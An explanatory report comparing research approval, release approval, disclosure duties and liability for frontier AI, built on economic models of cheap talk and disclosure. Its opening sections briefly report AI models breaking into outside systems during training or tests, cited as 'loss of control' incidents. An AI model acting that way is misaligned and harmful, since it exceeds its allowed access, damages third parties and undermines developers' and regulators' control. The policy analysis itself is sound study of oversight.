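# Approval and disclosure rules for frontier AI research when developers know more than regulators

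## The question and the rules being compared

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Much of their work is confidential research, meaning training, experiments and internal use of models that they do not show to outsiders. They know more about the dangers of that work than any government does. Economists call this asymmetric information because one party knows things relevant to a decision that the other does not.

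A state that wants to limit the danger from frontier AI research can require developers to get approval before they start the research, or before they release the result to anyone else. It can require them to disclose information without needing approval. Or it can impose neither requirement and make them pay for any damage they cause. Each rule also changes how developers behave. A company that expects a refusal may describe its plans more favourably, run fewer tests or drop a useful project, so a seemingly strict rule can leave the regulator knowing less than before.

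Product regulators normally step in when a product reaches customers, but AI can cause harm before then. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered the Hugging Face case.

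### The stages at which a rule can apply

A frontier model starts as a plan for a training run, which specifies the computing power, data and method. No model exists yet, so a regulator can examine only the developer's intentions, security and past conduct. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested that a licence at this stage could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new run.

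Training comes next. Its later part often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Many tasks require the model to run code or use other software, so it can affect the outside world if its containment fails. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy, calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability, regardless of plans for release. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A rule for this stage can apply in the middle of training as well as at the start.

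Once a model works, the developer's staff use it, often for weeks or months before anyone else does. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) collected what outsiders know about these periods in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on February 24, 2026 and announced it on April 7. Staff may work with a version that lacks the public product's safety filters, and internal models often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. Delaney and colleagues also think developers may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors. Some models would then never be released.

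A developer can release a model by letting customers use it on the developer's computers, or by publishing its weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to copy. Publishing the weights is very hard to undo. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, users posted them on several public websites within a week. Current US policy concentrates on release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that tells officials to develop a framework for government access to models up to thirty days before release. Whether a rule about "deployment" also covers internal use depends on its wording. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own systems, found that in most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

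The last stage comes after harm, usually in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

Developers already run their own approval procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The people who make and oversee those decisions work for the company or sit on the board of its foundation. The policy dispute is about whether the state should make any of these decisions.

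### Four options

Under *research approval*, certain research may not start until a regulator permits it. The main reason to require approval this early is that a later approval requirement cannot prevent harm during training or internal use. Anderljung and colleagues add that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that developers may never intend to release some models. They concede that such early approval is unusual, but they found precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can be tested, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

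Under *release approval*, developers may do research without permission but may not offer a finished model to outsiders until a regulator approves it. This is attractive because the regulator judges an existing model that its own experts can test, much as drug regulators judge a medicine on its trials.

A *disclosure requirement* obliges the developer to give specified information to a regulator, the public or both, but lets the work proceed in the meantime. It is meant to reduce how much the state doesn't know about the research, and California, New York and the European Union already have versions of it. Approval rules nearly always require some disclosure too, so the useful comparison is between disclosure with and without a regulator's veto.

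The remaining option is *liability* alone, a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It makes the developer, who knows most about the risk, pay for bad decisions, and the state does not need to know anything in advance. It works less well when the damage exceeds what the developer owns, or when nobody can trace the damage back to the developer.

### Three gaps in knowledge

"The developer knows more than the regulator" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

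Trade-secret protection often keeps regulators from demanding information that developers hold. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of how to design such rules, lists the choice of data, the model's architecture, its weights and the training procedure as examples. The natural remedy is a disclosure requirement backed by inspections, penalties for lying and protection for employees who report concealment. Someone in government must then be able to evaluate the disclosures. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues say in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure cannot work without this expertise, and Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

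Other facts are missing from the files because the developer never looked for them. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools; it concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced wider monitoring and put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company might want to avoid that overhead even if it had nothing to hide. A duty to disclose findings would not provide information about runs that nobody monitored. To get that information, the state has to require testing, withhold permission until the developer has done it, or send in outside testers.

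There are also things nobody knows. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that current training methods leave even a model's builders unsure what goal it is pursuing. Anderljung and colleagues note that users, not developers, keep finding ways to get better results from models already on the market, such as asking them to reason step by step. Neither a disclosure rule nor a list of standard tests can extract knowledge that nobody has. The remaining option is to proceed cautiously, with smaller steps, stronger containment, continuous monitoring and someone with the power to halt a run. Research approval can impose these conditions, but the official who writes them is guessing, as is the developer. Even careful testing leaves some doubt, because testers must infer a model's general behaviour from a finite set of test cases.

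The same fact can belong to each of these groups at different times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Nobody knew of the failures until that trial revealed them to OpenAI, and outsiders had to wait until the company published them.

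Research approval requires a decision at the planning stage, when there is the least evidence. The developer doesn't know much of what the regulator wants to know at that point either, so a regulator who demands the developer's secrets may learn little that settles the matter. Release approval allows a decision based on better evidence, because the developer has learned a great deal by then, but it may come too late to prevent part of the harm.

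### Updating a probability and setting an approval standard

In most economic models of these rules, a regulator starts with some probability that a project is safe, revises it when new information arrives, and permits the project if the revised probability is high enough.

Suppose developers propose 100 training runs that look alike from outside. Eighty are safe and 20 are dangerous. A safety test passes 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the dangerous ones.

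| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Dangerous | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Before the test, the regulator gives any one run an 80% chance of being safe. If the run passes, it belongs to a group of 78 of which 72 are safe, so the probability rises to 72/78, or about 92%. If it fails, the probability drops to 8/22, about 36%. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form reads:

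P(safe | pass) = P(safe) × P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass)

The two revised figures, weighted by how often each result occurs, average to the original 80%. A test whose workings the regulator understands therefore cannot raise the probability on average. If some results raise it, others must lower it.

The approval standard is the minimum probability of safety that a regulator requires to approve a run. Suppose a safe run brings society a benefit of 1 and a dangerous run a loss of 9. If the run is safe with probability *p*, the expected value of approving it is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is zero or more only when *p* is at least 0.9. In general, for a benefit *B* and a loss *L*, the standard is *L*/(*B* + *L*).

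The regulator's default decision is what it would do if it learned nothing from the developers. With a standard of 90%, the default is to refuse, because only 80% of runs are safe. With the test, the regulator does better by permitting the 78 runs that pass. Those runs yield 72 in benefits and 54 in losses, a net gain of 18, whereas refusing every run yields nothing and permitting every run loses 100. The regulator still permits six dangerous runs and refuses eight safe ones.

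The value of the same test depends on the standard. If the loss from a dangerous run is only 3, the standard is 75%. The regulator then permits the run by default, and the test matters because a failure can stop it. If the loss is 19, the standard is 95% and even a pass no longer secures permission, so a developer facing that regulator gains nothing by running the test.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people buying AI products of uncertain quality: a buyer who learns nothing about a particular product relies on the known share of bad products, and buys only if the expected value covers the price. Unlike a buyer, a regulator has no market price to consult, and most of the loss from its mistakes falls on other people. People disagree about how large a loss to assume. Guha and colleagues warn against heavy rules based on unmeasured risks, citing the alarm over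 synthetic biology in 2010, when the feared catastrophes did not occur. They wrote before the break-ins of 2026, which weaken the comparison for hacking but leave the risk from biological weapons largely unsettled.

The example also assumes information that AI regulators do not have. There is no set of 100 similar runs in which to count the dangerous ones, and nobody knows how often a dangerous model would pass a given test. The calculation also depends on the regulator seeing every result. If the developer runs the test three times in private, with independent outcomes, and shows only a pass, a dangerous run has about a 66% chance of producing at least one pass. The probability that a run is safe after a displayed pass is then 86%, which is below the standard. A regulator unaware of the hidden attempts would still put that probability at 92% and approve the run.

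Approval can also operate with no stated standard. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary from June 2026, called the US government's handling of new models a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew. Its prediction that the government would refuse every request for general release until some standard existed was too strong. By De Mooy's account, the shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models lasted nineteen days and the restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. But the government still had not published its criteria in August, so developers could not tell which tests were worth running.

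### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show how a rule affects a developer that understands it and pursues its own interest, including whether the developer will test and whether others can infer what it knows from its silence. Laboratory experiments check whether real people reason that way, usually in short games for small sums. Drugs, chemicals and pathogen research offer long records of how actual firms behaved under approval and disclosure rules, though the products differ from AI in ways that may matter, above all in how well anyone can test them. The record of AI rules covers AI developers themselves but is short. Legal and practical studies examine conditions that the economic models assume, such as an agency with the authority, staff and technical standards to carry out its rule. Guha and colleagues found no US agency with the position or the resources to audit AI systems.

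## Cheap talk: what a regulator can learn from unverified claims

A regulator who cannot test a planned training run has to rely partly on what the developer says about it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. A developer's prediction that its next model will be easy to control is close to cheap talk, because the model doesn't exist yet and a failed prediction could be an honest mistake. A regulator can still learn from cheap talk, but how much depends on how far the two sides disagree about what should happen.

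### One developer and one regulator

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who learns a fact and a receiver who doesn't. The sender sends a message, which may be false, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Each side knows what the other wants, and the receiver cannot commit in advance to how it will respond.

To apply this to AI, let the fact be how safe a planned run is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The action is how much freedom the regulator grants on the same scale, for example how much computing power the developer may use before it must stop for a review. The regulator wants the freedom to equal the safety. The developer wants more than that by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance from its ideal:

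Regulator's loss = (safety − freedom)²

Developer's loss = (safety + *b* − freedom)²

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the regulator believes every report. A developer whose run has a safety of 0.4 would report 0.5 and get the freedom it wants. If the regulator expected this and subtracted 0.1 from every report, the developer would add 0.2 instead. Whatever correction the regulator applies, the developer gains by reporting a slightly higher number than the regulator expects, so the regulator cannot learn a run's exact safety from the report.

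Vaguer reports can survive, because a developer can then exaggerate only by a large step. Suppose developers report just "low" or "high", with the cut between them at a safety of *c*. After "low", the regulator knows that safety lies between 0 and *c* and grants the average, *c*/2. After "high", it grants (1 + *c*)/2. A developer exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two reports, so its ideal has to lie halfway between the two grants:

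*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the regulator grants 0.15 after a report of "low" and 0.65 after a report of "high". A developer with a safety of 0.25 would like 0.35. It truthfully reports "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than the 0.65 it would get by exaggerating. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The equilibrium relies on the developer not wanting unlimited freedom, perhaps because an accident would ruin the company.

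At a bias *b* of 0.1, there is no room for a third report. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's graduate course at MIT (2024) shows that each range of safety must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, so three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three reports, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 the cut between the two reports reaches zero, so every developer says "high" and the regulator learns nothing.

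Both sides lose from this breakdown. With a bias of 0.1 and no communication, the regulator's average loss is 0.083 and the developer's is 0.093. The two vague reports lower these losses to 0.031 and 0.041, and complete honesty would lower them to 0 and 0.01. The developer would therefore like to commit to telling the truth before it knows how safe its run is, but once it knows, it wants to exaggerate.

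The regulator might do better to let the developer decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that handing the decision to the informed party works better than listening to its advice, unless the conflict of interest is large. In the example, a developer free to choose would always pick a level 0.1 too high, but the regulator's loss would be only 0.01. Capping the developer's choice at 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.009. But squared losses treat too much freedom and too little as equally bad. A regulator worried about a catastrophe would consider too much freedom worse, so this argument for self-regulation applies to moderate risks at most.

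Even the vague reports are not guaranteed. Joel Sobel points out in *Signaling Games* (2007) that there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the regulator ignores every message, so developers have no reason to make their messages informative. Babbling is possible even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Economists usually assume that people reach the most informative equilibrium, which in this model is better for both sides.

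### When the decision is yes or no

An approval rule often leaves less room for compromise than a sliding scale. Sobel also shows that cheap talk conveys no information if every sender prefers the same action regardless of what it knows. If all developers want permission no matter how dangerous their projects are, they will all say whatever gets it. The regulator can learn from a request only if some developers would rather drop a project they know is dangerous.

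Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, examined this case with an applicant who gains more than the decision-maker from a good project but loses the same amount from a bad one. In the earlier example, a safe run is worth 1 to the regulator and a dangerous run is worth −9, so its approval standard is a 90% probability of safety. The developer has its own estimate of that probability, but the regulator knows only that this estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60% and 100%. The regulator's own estimate therefore starts at 80%, which is below its standard, so it refuses by default.

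If the developer gains 2 from a safe run and still loses 9 from a dangerous one, it recommends runs whose probability of safety is at least 9/11, or about 82%. Those runs average about 91%, so the regulator approves them all, including some it would refuse if it could see the developer's estimate. If the developer gains 3 from a safe run, its threshold drops to 75% and the average drops to 87.5%. The regulator then refuses every run, and the developer loses even those that both sides would have wanted.

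Garfagnini and colleagues found that this pattern holds generally. When the applicant's bias is small, the regulator follows its advice, so the outcome is the same as if the applicant had decided. When the bias is large enough, a regulator who refuses by default ignores the advice, but one who approves by default can always trust an applicant who advises against its own project.

The assumption of an equal loss is generous to AI developers, since much of the damage from an accident could fall on other people. A developer that gains only 1 from a safe run but bears a third of the damage from a dangerous one also has a standard of 75%, and the regulator ignores its advice too. Liability could therefore make a developer's advice more believable, as well as compensating victims. Expertise inside the regulator also helps, because in the model a regulator with its own evidence needs the applicant's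 recommendation only when that evidence is inconclusive.

Developers may also be able to rank their projects honestly even when they would exaggerate the merits of each one. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good the buyer picks, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. If the value of each good and the value of buying nothing are all uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, telling the buyer which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a regulator willing to permit one of two training runs could ask the developer which is safer. The answer would be credible only if the developer had no reason to prefer the riskier run, but more capable models may well be both riskier and more profitable.

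### Several firms competing for one market

Frontier developers have rivals who understand the technology, so a regulator could consult several developers. But in Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn gains nothing from the second if both are biased in the same direction, and always gains if their biases are opposed.

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, argue that competition can make a regulator's information worse. In their model, an incumbent holds the market with a product of known quality. A new technology would let the incumbent and any number of entrants offer new products, whose qualities are independent draws from the same distribution. The firms know all these qualities, while the regulator knows only the distribution. Each firm makes a recommendation or stays silent, and the regulator then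 approves or refuses the technology for the whole industry.

If the regulator approves, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to the product's quality, while the other firms earn nothing. The regulator wants the winning product to be as good as possible and doesn't care who makes it, but it counts harm as an extra loss if quality falls below a threshold. The old product is good enough to avoid this loss. Callander and Li assume that firms recommend whatever earns them the most and stay silent when the decision makes no difference to them.

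When there is only one firm, the regulator can follow that firm's advice. The firm keeps the market with or without the new technology, so it wants the technology only if its new product is better than its old one, which is also when society benefits.

When the incumbent has rivals, it supports the technology only if its new product is better than the old one and would win the market. It hides improvements that would let a rival displace it. An entrant earns nothing today, so it recommends approval whenever it would win, even with a harmful product. The table shows the outcomes with one entrant, an old product of quality 10 and a harm threshold of 5.

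| Incumbent's new product | Entrant's new product | Incumbent's advice | Entrant's advice | Decision if the default is to refuse | Decision if the default is to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | Approve | Silent | Approve | Approve |
| 12 | 15 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse (mistake) | Approve |
| 2 | 4 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve (mistake) |
| 7 | 6 | Refuse | Silent | Refuse | Refuse |

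The regulator hears the same advice whether the entrant's winning product is worth 15 or 4. It learns from the entrant's support who would win but nothing about how good the product is, so it makes its default decision.

A regulator that refuses by default approves only when the incumbent recommends it. It never lets a harmful product through, but it loses the product worth 15, and few people notice because they never see the benefits. A regulator that approves by default refuses only when no firm asks for approval. It can then infer that the incumbent would win, since any entrant with a winning product would have asked, and that the incumbent still prefers its old product. This regulator's mistakes are visible because they cause harm.

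The default depends on the number of firms and on how much the regulator fears harm. With more firms there are more draws, so the best new product is likely to be better. Beyond a certain number of firms, a regulator with a moderate fear of harm switches from refusing by default to approving by default, while one who cares overwhelmingly about harm never switches.

### The probability of approval

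For a regulator of this last kind, approval requires the incumbent's new product to beat both the old product and every rival. Let *F* be the chance that any one firm's new product is worse than the old one, and let *n* be the number of firms, including the incumbent. All the new products are worse with probability *F*ⁿ, so at least one is better with probability 1 − *F*ⁿ. Because the firms draw from the same distribution, the best product is equally likely to belong to any of them, and it belongs to the incumbent one time in *n*. This gives:

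P(approval) = (1 − *F*ⁿ) ÷ *n*

With *F* at 0.5, the results are:

| Number of firms | Some new product beats the old one | Regulator approves | Regulator refuses a worthwhile technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 19.4% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10.0% | 89.9% |

The probability of approval falls less steeply as the number of firms rises if most new products are poor. With *F* at 0.9, it falls from 10% with one firm to 6.5% with ten. But at any value of *F*, the regulator approves only one in *n* of the technologies that would have been an improvement.

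Callander and Li contrast this with Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that competition encourages innovation because an entrant has no existing profits to lose. In their model, having no profits to lose also makes an entrant's advice worthless. If the regulator refuses by default, it would do best to bar all entrants and leave the incumbent with a monopoly. An outsider might suspect that the incumbent had captured the regulator, even if the regulator was pursuing the public interest as it saw it.

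Callander and Li illustrate their model with FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent broadcaster RCA told the US communications regulator that FM signals would interfere with AM radio and early television. The regulator couldn't test these claims and restricted FM, which delayed its spread for well over a decade. The case fits the model, but it was chosen to illustrate it, so it cannot show how often incumbents mislead regulators in this way.

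### How much depends on the assumptions

With three or more firms, there is another equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth. The regulator ignores any single firm that disagrees with the rest, so no firm can gain by lying alone. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because it requires firms with nothing at stake to lobby for a rival's benefit. That is reasonable if lobbying takes effort. But a firm with nothing at stake has no reason to lie when a regulator asks it directly, and a small concern for its reputation might keep it honest.

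Wolitzky doubts that a related arrangement with two senders is robust. The receiver responds to any disagreement by doing something both senders dislike, so an honest mistake by either would set off the punishment. With three firms, two can outvote one that is mistaken, but this offers no protection if two lie together. Real competitors are also rarely indifferent to each other's success. The falling probabilities in the table therefore describe what happens if firms speak only when it benefits them, and a regulator who could get disinterested firms to testify might learn much more.

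The assumption that one firm takes the whole market matters less. If several firms profit from the existing technology, several have something to lose, and the regulator can believe more of them. AI is closer to this case, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn money from current models. But each firm still bases its recommendation on its own prospects, so the regulator gets only partial information about whether the technology is good overall.

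The result depends on the lack of checkable evidence. Callander and Li exclude technologies for which firms can give the regulator hard information about the outcome, those that allow small-scale experiments, and those whose harms are small and clear enough for liability to restrain firms. Their model suits innovations that are hard to reverse and whose effects nobody can demonstrate beforehand. Many real statements, such as safety claims that a developer must sign under threat of a fine, fall somewhere between cheap talk and proof. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum, along which lying is possible but has a downside for the speaker.

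### Three ways to get better advice

Callander and Li suggest giving the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. Suppose it earns 10 a year from its old product and values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. Its new product would earn 20 a year, but an entrant would displace it as soon as the protection ended. The incumbent recommends approval if

20 × (1 − 0.9^*T*) > 10,

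where *T* is the number of years of protection, so seven years are enough. If the new product would earn only 12 a year, the incumbent needs eighteen. The regulator doesn't know which figure is right, and each extra year delays the arrival of better products. For AI, even seven years would cover many generations of models, and a national regulator could not enforce the monopoly against developers abroad.

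Another remedy is to let entrants compete in the existing market first and then listen to the winner, which is credible because it has something to lose. This works best if success with the old technology predicts success with the new one. If it doesn't, the winner will often hide a new technology that favours another firm. AI developers already compete to sell current models, so this remedy would require little change, but it makes the market leader the regulator's main adviser.

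The last proposal is to allow takeovers. The incumbent buys the firm with the best new product and then has an incentive to recommend it. In the model, this always brings the best available product to market. But the entrant cannot get approval without the incumbent, so it must accept a price of zero. Callander and Li concede that entrants would then have no incentive to innovate, and that a real policy would need to give them more bargaining power. Takeovers among frontier developers would also leave fewer companies able to judge each other's work.

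### What the model leaves out for AI

Much of the set-up resembles the situation in AI, including the gap in knowledge between firms and regulators. Callander and Li cite the OpenAI board's 2023 statement that its chief executive had not been "consistently candid" as evidence that AI firms are willing to misrepresent what they know. This is weak evidence that firms mislead regulators, since the statement concerned his dealings with the board. Callander and Li accept that it is hard to prove that AI firms have misled policymakers.

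Their regulator makes one decision for a whole industry, much like deciding whether to allow a category of work at all, such as training models with live access to the internet. Research approval would normally apply to one project at a time, and each developer would support its own. That is closer to the single-applicant model, except that the regulator could also consult rivals. A rival might have the opposite bias, in which case Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that its testimony would help, provided the rival knew anything about a confidential project.

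A more serious problem is that profit and social value are the same in the model. Harm occurs only when a product is poor, and a poor product earns its maker little, which is why the regulator can trust a lone firm. But the same ability, such as finding flaws in software, can make an AI model both very profitable and dangerous. If an AI model would earn a monopolist 15 a year and do 20 worth of damage to other people, the monopolist would still recommend it. Without competitors, the incumbent no longer fears being displaced, but its profit can still conflict with social value. The case for protecting a leading AI developer is therefore much weaker than the model implies.

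The firms in the model also know exactly how good every product will be. Callander and Li argue that their main result still holds if firms are unsure, as long as they know more than the regulator. But a regulator who fears harm more than the firms do can no longer rely fully on the incumbent, because the incumbent will recommend a technology that is good on average even if it carries some risk of disaster. Some competition can then be useful, because an incumbent that expects to beat strong rivals probably has a better product than one that faces none. Adding more firms doesn't remove the risk if they all share uncertainty about the technology.

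Callander and Li assume the innovation already exists and ask only whether it reaches the market, so their model describes release approval better than research approval. Its conditions rarely hold together in AI, because the developer knows little before training, and afterwards outside testers can examine the AI system, so the regulator no longer depends on cheap talk.

The regulator must also know that the technology exists. A regulator that approves by default can learn from entrants' silence only because it knows there is a technology they could have supported. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist or how developers use them. A regulator often needs facts about a system's capabilities or computing power to establish jurisdiction, but it cannot demand those facts until it has established jurisdiction.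 Developers may therefore be silent about confidential research only because nobody asked them about it.

The main model also does not cover the decision to do the research, which Callander and Li discuss briefly as a problem of entry. If entering costs money and the regulator listens to entrants only when there are many of them, no company wants to enter alone, and all may stay out. An approval rule could therefore stop projects before anyone applies for approval. The model also treats lobbying only as advice, whereas *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) adds that an industry gains political power as its market grows.

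## Disclosure rules: what developers reveal and what they choose to test

A developer that has tested a model may hold verifiable evidence, which it can withhold but not fake. For example, if the regulator can reproduce a test, the developer can hide a failure but cannot falsely claim a pass. The regulator then has to decide what to infer when the developer discloses nothing. A duty to disclose changes both that inference and the developer's incentive to test.

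### How silence becomes bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their goods even when no law requires it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the process behind this, which economists call unraveling. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience infers that the silent firms have worse news. The firm with the second-best news then wants to separate itself from the rest, so it discloses too, and so on.

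Suppose five developers have evidence that their planned runs are 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% likely to be safe. The regulator knows these five figures but not which developer has which, and it grants more freedom to runs that appear safer. If nobody discloses, it treats every run as 75% likely to be safe, so the developers at 95% and 85% disclose their evidence. The other three average 65%, so the developer at 75% discloses too. The last two average 60%, so the developer at 65% also discloses. Only the developer at 55% stays silent, and the regulator knows its figure because no other is left.

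Each of these developers gains from looking slightly safer, but developers often don't when the regulator's decision is yes or no. If the regulator permits any run that is at least 70% likely to be safe, both silence and disclosure can be equilibria. In the first, all five developers stay silent and the regulator permits them all because their average is 75%, so none gains by disclosing. In the second, the regulator expects safe developers to disclose, so it assumes a silent developer's run is only 60% likely to be safe and refuses it, which leads the three safest developers to disclose.

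### Why some developers stay silent

Disclosure can hurt a developer, perhaps because the evidence would help a rival. Suppose that in the first version of the example, disclosing hurts a developer as much as losing 12 percentage points of apparent safety. The top two still disclose. The developer at 75% would get the equivalent of 63% if it disclosed, which is worse than the 65% it gets by staying silent along with the two below it. The regulator therefore cannot tell those three apart.

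Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling also stops when the audience doesn't know whether a firm has any evidence. A developer with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that firms without results make silence look better than it otherwise would, which benefits firms with bad results. A firm without results would like to prove that it has none, but a private auditor can hardly certify that no result exists anywhere in the company. The state has a better chance because it can compel testimony under oath.

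Frontier AI fits this description well, since some developers have not monitored all their own training runs. Developers may also be unsure who will react to a disclosure, which CLS Blue Sky Blog gives as another reason for silence. For example, evidence that a model is very good at finding software flaws could attract customers and alarm a regulator.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

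Suppose developers propose 100 projects, of which 80 are safe, and the regulator permits a project if it is at least 70% likely to be safe. Half of the developers have run a conclusive test, so 40 have passing results and 10 have failing ones. The regulator cannot see who has tested.

If disclosure is voluntary, the 40 developers that passed reveal their results, while the 50 without a result and the 10 that failed stay silent. Forty of these 60 silent developers' projects are safe, or 67%, so the regulator refuses them all. A developer that hasn't tested therefore has a strong reason to do so, since a test would give it an 80% chance of permission and staying silent leads to refusal.

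Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose every test result, and they all obey. The regulator can infer only that a silent developer ran no test, so it still estimates an 80% chance that the developer's project is safe and permits it. Because a developer that doesn't test is certain to get permission, and testing would lower its chance of permission to 80%, it has a reason not to test even if the test is free.

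A 70% standard fits a society that gains 3 from each safe project and loses 7 from each dangerous one. Before the cost of testing, the results are:

| Disclosure | Who tests | Safe projects that go ahead | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Half | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| Mandatory | Half | 80 | 10 | 170 |
| Voluntary | Everyone | 80 | 0 | 240 |
| Mandatory | Nobody | 80 | 20 | 100 |

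If the amount of testing stays the same, the duty to disclose is better than voluntary disclosure, because the regulator stops refusing 40 safe projects on suspicion. Once developers adjust how much they test, the duty is much worse. But voluntary disclosure encourages testing only if the regulator already believes that many developers have results. If fewer than about 42% have tested, a silent developer's project still has at least a 70% chance of being safe. The regulator then permits silent developers under either rule, so neither rule gives them a reason to test.

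*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds the same paradox in product markets. Assuming that testing is free, sellers will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result, so the seller might as well test and publish. Under mandatory disclosure, a silent seller can credibly claim that it has not tested.

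In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the cost of testing varies between firms, and buyers respond to risk by buying less. Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer harm worth 4. Before accounting for harm, buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and production is free. The firm's best profit per potential buyer is 2.5 if buyers know the product is harmless, 0.9 if they know it is harmful, and 1.6 if they know only the average harm of 2. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth 0.1, because the firm can adjust its price to the result and so raise its average profit from 1.6 to 1.7. Under voluntary disclosure, if half the firms have tested, buyers expect harm of 2.67 from a firm that discloses nothing, which reduces its profit to 1.34. A test gives that firm an even chance of raising its profit to 2.5, so the test is worth 0.58.

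Testing is more valuable to a firm when disclosure is voluntary, because the firm can hide a bad result and because it faces more suspicion if it has no result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which. Their model therefore shows that a duty to disclose might backfire, but not that it usually does.

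More testing isn't always an improvement either. In the example, the information is worth 0.58 to the firm but would be worth only 0.2 to society if every buyer learned it and paid just the cost of production. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. He distinguished information that creates value from mere foreknowledge. A test creates value if it lets a developer repair a model before using it, but may not if it only lets the developer announce good news sooner.

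Shavell's argument for a duty on sellers to disclose assumes that both sides know equally little before the investigation. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider an owner who already suspects that there is water under her house. If she must disclose a surveyor's report, she may choose not to hire a surveyor, because buyers will then take her for an owner of a sound house who didn't bother to get a survey. Mandatory disclosure is still better in their basic model, but voluntary disclosure can be better when survey costs differ or owners can make repairs before the sale. A developer that suspects a problem with its model is in a similar position, and may know better than anyone which test to avoid.

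They also propose an intermediate rule under which the seller must disclose, but only after the contract is concluded. This preserves more of the incentive to investigate than disclosure before the sale, and the buyer still learns of the defect in time to repair it. The equivalent rule for AI would let developers report certain results after the regulator has granted permission. That could work where the regulator can still add safeguards, but not where harm would come quickly and be hard to reverse.

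### Enforcement and liability

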